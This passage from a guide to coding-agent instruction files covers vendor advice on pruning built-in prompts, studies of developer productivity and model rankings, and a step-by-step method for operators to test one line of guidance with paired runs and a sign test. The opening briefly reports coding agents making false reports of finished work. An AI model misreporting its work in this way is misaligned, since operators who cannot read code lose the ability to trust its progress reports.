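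The other is about false reports of finished work, which made up more than a fifth of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the agent to check every claim in a progress report against tool output. In Anthropic's tests, this almost eliminated made-up reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. An operator who can't read code has particular reason to try it.

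### Advice to delete old instructions

Rajasekaran's idea that scaffolding goes out of date has since become general advice at both companies. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's built-in prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old prompt, for example, told Claude to write no comments by default, which was wrong for some projects. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code. Some old instructions also contradicted the operator's, and Claude had to work to reconcile them.

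OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that shorter built-in prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% in a sample of its own tests and cut costs by 33% to 67%. It doesn't describe the tests or the prompts, and it says that results will vary. It recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, which is Rajasekaran's method.

The companies now tell operators to trim their own files too. Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* strongly recommends checking skills and AGENTS.md, because GPT-6 Astra follows them more closely than earlier models did, and one unclear line can make it stop early. The guide suggests having the agent name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it pause or depart from the request, so the operator can find the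 line to fix.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, goes furthest. Hills quotes Cherny's advice to people who use it: "every 6 months delete your Claude MD."

Independent evidence supports part of this. In Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Code did no better on average than a harness with a tiny built-in prompt, which suggests that long general instructions add little for capable models. But like the companies' coding tests, that comparison measures only whether code works, not whether an agent without an instruction file would still use the library a team has chosen or run the right test command. The companies also have a commercial reason to present each new model as needing less help.

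Removing part of a procedure may be worse than deleting all of it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found this with plans that lacked a step, but nobody has repeated their experiment with current models.

Deleting instructions is also riskier with weaker models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the built-in prompts Claude Code sent to different models. The Opus 4.8 prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with automatic memory switched off. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still got the full 2,094-word prompt, including rules against unnecessary comments and error handling. Anthropic evidently thought its smaller models still needed those rules.

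A post archived by the newsletter The Code points out that a project's skills also guide other contributors' agents, which may run on different models. Guidance that helps GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Luna may hold back GPT-6 Astra. A team that prunes its shared files for the strongest model should therefore test them with the weakest model its members use.

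## How an operator can test a piece of guidance

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell operators to test guidance on their own work. Operators usually do this by adding a line to the instruction file, working with it for a few days and noticing whether the agent seems better. Studies of software developers suggest that such impressions can be badly wrong.

### Felt speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run at METR in early 2025 with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The tasks came from large projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. After the developers listed their tasks, a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

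Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What the developers expected | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
| What the records showed | 119 |

Experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their simple notes were more accurate than their overall impression.

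The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes, found evidence for five, and note that many of them are specific to the setting they studied. They think better prompting or scaffolding might have turned the slowdown into a gain.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR had difficulty updating the result. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more.

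METR calls these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

AI probably does speed developers up now, but people's estimates of the speedup remain far higher than anything METR has measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On two or more questions, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest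 gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Vibe Coding* and found the same gap between self-reports and independent measurements. They conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature projects. Nobody has run an experiment designed to test that, but the possibility is a good reason to test guidance on the real project rather than a fresh demo.

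None of these studies tested an instruction file or a skill. I expect impressions of guidance to be even less reliable, since one line in a file probably has a smaller effect than having an agent at all. Timing also makes these impressions less reliable, because people tend to write a new rule just after something has gone wrong. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time and has just failed it, it will probably pass the next time whether or not anyone adds a rule.

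### Blind replays of people's own sessions

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested a different kind of impression, people's sense of which agent suits them. Sixteen users of coding agents, six of them in non-technical jobs, each supplied a recorded session. From each recording, the researchers built a simulated user that made the same requests and objections as the person. The simulated user then worked with three agents for up to three replies each.

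The participants first predicted how the three agents would rank. Then they read the replays without knowing which agent was which and ranked the agents again. Fourteen of the 16 changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

Those numbers are close to what guessing would produce. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so a random prediction matches the final ranking one time in six and the final first choice one time in three:

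Expected to change their ranking: 16 × 5/6 ≈ 13

Expected to change their first choice: 16 × 2/3 ≈ 11

Well-known models fell the most in participants' rankings. Six of the seven participants who used Claude Code expected Claude Opus 5.5 to come first, but only three ranked it first after reading the replays. Twelve of the 16 participants concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

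The second rankings may be wrong, because they are also impressions, based on one short replay per agent. A lucky run could easily have changed the order. The agents also worked in partly reconstructed projects, without a network connection or the usual installed software. But the study shows how much a judgement can change when the name is hidden, and an operator can hide the names too.

### Choosing the tasks

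An operator can test guidance by running an agent on the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the guidance and once without. In this respect, testing guidance for an agent is easier than testing how AI affects people. METR had to compare different tasks because a developer who has solved a task can't solve it again as if for the first time.

Fixing the task in advance also prevents people from holding back tasks that would change the result. In METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

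Suppose the manager of the community hall has read that agents do better when they try out their own work. The manager wants to know whether this line belongs in the booking website's instruction file:

```
Before you say a change is done, open the website and use the part you changed.
```

The best test tasks are old requests in the manager's original words. The most useful are those the agent sometimes gets wrong, because a task it always passes or always fails can't show an improvement unless the guidance is very effective. Requests that needed a second or third message are good candidates.

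To find out which tasks really have mixed results, the manager can run each one two or three times without the new line. These runs have to use the same agent the manager will use. Khatri screened 84 candidate tasks with Codex to find ones with mixed results, and added four to the experiment. Of the 15 tasks that both Codex and Claude Code later attempted, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other.

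If about a quarter of requests give mixed results, as in the repeated benchmark runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, an operator would need about 80 old requests to find 20 mixed tasks. A small website may not have that many, and then a trial can only detect very large effects.

A trial needs new runs both with and without the line of guidance, because reusing the screening runs as the baseline can bias the comparison. Suppose the agent passes a task half the time, and the operator picks that task because the agent has just failed it. New runs with a useless line will still pass half the time, but compared with the failed screening run, the line will seem to have raised the pass rate by 50 points.

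It also helps to add a few tasks that the agent always passes, because guidance can do harm. A trial of only tasks that were already hard for Codex might have missed most of the damage from Dhuri's rule about idempotency keys.

### Checks that don't require reading code

For each task, the operator needs a list of things to try in the finished program, each with a yes or no answer. Old tasks make this fairly easy, because the operator already knows what went wrong the first time. A card for one task might look like this:

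```
Task 7: evening bookings appear on the wrong day
Start from: the website as it was on 3 March
Request: the message sent that day, word for word

Pass only if every answer is yes:
1. Book Friday at 9 pm. Does the calendar show Friday?
2. Book Friday at 10 am. Does the calendar show Friday?
3. Are last month's bookings still there?
4. Does the confirmation email give the right day?
```

Like the second set of hidden tests in SWE-bench, the third and fourth checks are meant to catch changes that break what worked before. The operator should write the card before any runs, since it's tempting to relax a standard after seeing a nearly correct result.

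These checks only cover what a user can see, so they won't reveal a security flaw. The trial can show whether a line of guidance helps the agent finish its tasks, but if the site handles payments or private data, a programmer still has to review its security.

The agent must also start from the project as it was before the real fix. Putting back the old files isn't enough if the project's saved history still contains the solution. Khatri deleted the later history and blocked access to GitHub. An operator can ask an agent to prepare the copies in a separate session:

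```
Copy the website as it was on 3 March, before the calendar fix, into a new folder. Leave out the project's saved history and anything written after that date. Use made-up bookings, and make sure the copy can't send real emails.
```

With a public project, unlike a private website, the agent may also be able to find the fix online, as some agents did in Liu and Han's early runs.

### Running both versions

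Each task needs two copies of the project that are identical except that only one has the new line in its instruction file. Deleting the line from the other copy is better than telling the agent to ignore it. The model, the settings and the wording of the request should stay the same. The harness version should too, so it makes sense to run both copies on the same day and toss a coin for which goes first.

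Every run should start in a new session. Some harnesses keep notes between sessions, and the operator should turn that off, or the second run may benefit from the first. If the agent asks a question, the operator should give the same answer under both versions.

The operator should test only one change at a time, as Rajasekaran learned to do with the three-agent harness. It also helps if someone else renames the folders, so that whoever checks the websites doesn't know which version has the new line. The agent's final message might reveal which version it built, so the operator should check the website before reading the message.

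Some runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a lost internet connection. Liu and Han excluded these runs but counted those that reached a time or length limit. An operator can follow the same rule if they decide on it in advance.

Three things are worth writing down for every run. Here are two made-up tasks:

| Task | New line | Passed every check | Cost | Opened the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
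| 7. Evening bookings | No | No | $0.90 | No |
| 7. Evening bookings | Yes | Yes | $1.30 | Yes |
| 8. Cancellation email | No | Yes | $0.70 | No |
| 8. Cancellation email | Yes | Yes | $0.80 | No |

The last column shows whether the agent followed the line, which helps explain a disappointing result. If the agent rarely opened the website, the line may need different wording. If it opened the website every time and failed just as often, the advice doesn't help with these tasks. An operator who can't read the session log can ask another agent to find and quote the step where the first agent opened the website.

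A trial of 20 tasks takes 40 runs. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code cost $1.15 a task without an instruction file. At that rate, the 40 runs would cost about $46, plus the cost of the screening runs. If each check takes five minutes, checking adds more than three hours. That is a lot of effort for a line that will matter only twice, but it may be reasonable for one that every session will load.

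### What five wins out of six means

Suppose the agent passes 11 of the 20 tasks without the line and 15 with it, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points. On 14 tasks the result is the same either way, so those tasks can't show which version is better. Of the other six, the agent passes five only with the line and one only without it.

If the line did nothing, each of those six tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Six tosses can come out in 64 equally likely orders. Seven of those have at least five heads, and seven have at least five tails:

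p = (7 + 7) / 64 ≈ 0.22

A useless line would produce a result at least this lopsided in about one trial in five (p = 0.22, two-sided sign test). The test also counts equally lopsided results against the line, since a rule can do harm. The trial was too small to tell whether the line helps. The 0.22 is not the probability that the line is useless.

Now suppose ten tasks differ and the line wins nine of them, for example because the agent passed seven tasks without it and 15 with it. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible orders, and 22 of them are at least that lopsided:

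p = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.02

A useless line would produce a result like this about once in 50 trials, which is a p-value of about 0.02. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it is fairly good evidence that the line helps on tasks like these.

An operator doesn't have to calculate anything. The table gives the number of wins needed to get below 0.05:

| Tasks with different results | Wins needed |
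|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Impossible |
| 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 |
| 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 15 |

With more tasks, a smaller share of wins is enough. Kim and colleagues used the same test on 89 recorded sessions to see whether their simulated user could distinguish an agent told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to from one told to repeat them. The first agent did better on 52 sessions, worse on 23, and tied on the rest. It won 69% of the sessions that differed, which is less than five out of six, but the p-value was 0.001.

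Testing many lines makes false positives more likely. If an operator tests ten useless lines and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance that at least one seems to work is as high as 40%. Any line that passes should therefore get a second trial, preferably on different tasks.

### More tasks or more runs

Detecting small gains takes far more tasks than most operators have. Khatri estimates that an operator would need about 120 to 200 tasks to detect a 10-point gain four times out of five.

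Repeating each task appears to make an effect easier to detect, based on the figures in Khatri's paper, although Khatri also says that it "barely helps". With 17 tasks and three runs of each, the simulated experiment detected a 15-point effect 13% of the time. Ten runs of each raised that to 58%, although the experiment still missed the effect 42% of the time.

Repeating a task makes it clearer which version of the guidance does better, unless the agent always passes that task. Suppose an agent passes each of 20 tasks half the time, and a new line of guidance raises that to 80%. With one run of each version per task, a sign test would give a p-value below 0.05 in only a little over a third of trials. With three runs of each version per task, counting a win for whichever passes more often, that would rise to about four fifths of trials.

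This calculation assumes that the line helps equally on every task. In practice, a line about time zones might fix two tasks and do nothing for the other 18, and no number of repeats would make that result significant. Khatri is right that new tasks are better than repeats when both are available, but an operator who has run out of old requests should still repeat the tasks that gave mixed results.

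Three runs of one task count as one task in the sign test. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### What a small trial can detect

Even with perfectly chosen tasks, a 20-task trial can only detect a large effect on the pass rate. The 20-point gain in the first example was too small to detect. Most gains from instruction files in published experiments were much smaller, so an operator's trial usually won't show clearly whether the pass rate changed.

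Changes in cost are easier to detect, because nearly every pair of runs differs in cost. If the version with the new line costs more on 16 of 20 tasks, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.01, even if the pass rate hasn't changed. Large cost increases like GPT-5.2's in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues could well show up in a trial of this size. A few very long runs can distort the total, so the operator should also count the tasks that became more expensive.

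Changes in behaviour are often the easiest to detect. If an agent never opens the website without the line but opens it on six tasks with the line, the p-value is already 0.03. A line that asks for something the agent often does anyway takes more runs to test.

These results are enough for many decisions. If a line raises the cost of almost every task without helping the agent pass more of them, the operator can reasonably delete it. If it makes the agent follow a convention the operator cares about and adds little cost, it may be worth keeping even if the pass rate stays the same. Before the first run, the operator should decide which results would justify keeping the line, because with three columns of results it's easy to find one that looks good.

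The tasks are worth keeping because an operator can rerun them after changing the model, updating the harness or editing several lines of the file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a team without such tests tends to find problems only once the software is in use, and that fixing one problem can create others.

### Questions to ask of advice found online

Nobody has time to test every tip. Four questions can rule out many of them without a single run.

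**Does it contain information the agent could not find itself?** A strong model doesn't need a description of a project's folders, but it can't learn from the hall's code that the caretaker takes some bookings by phone and enters them the next morning, so a gap in the calendar isn't always free. A copied file of tips can't contain that fact either. General advice written by others is most likely to help when it describes an outside tool that the model knows poorly, as the K guidance did.

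If a program can verify that the guidance was followed, as with formatting rules, the operator can ask an agent to set up a hook instead of adding a line to the instruction file.

Advice about coding agents goes out of date quickly, so the operator should check that it is still true by looking for a date and trying any command or file path it mentions. The operator should take particular care with instructions that correct a model's bad habit, because a newer model may no longer have it.

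**Which model was it tested on?** Khatri warns that the findings about instruction files apply to the versions of Claude and GPT tested. Tsuchida and colleagues added a reason to a rule and found that the same sentence can work differently on two models from the same company.

How a person works with an agent can also matter. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 replayed sessions. GPT-6 Sol came first when the opening request was detailed, and Opus 5.5 came first when it was brief. The two groups had only 26 and 32 sessions, with one replay per model, so the exact order could change. Still, a tip from someone who writes a page of requirements before each task may not suit someone who starts with one sentence and corrects the agent along the way.
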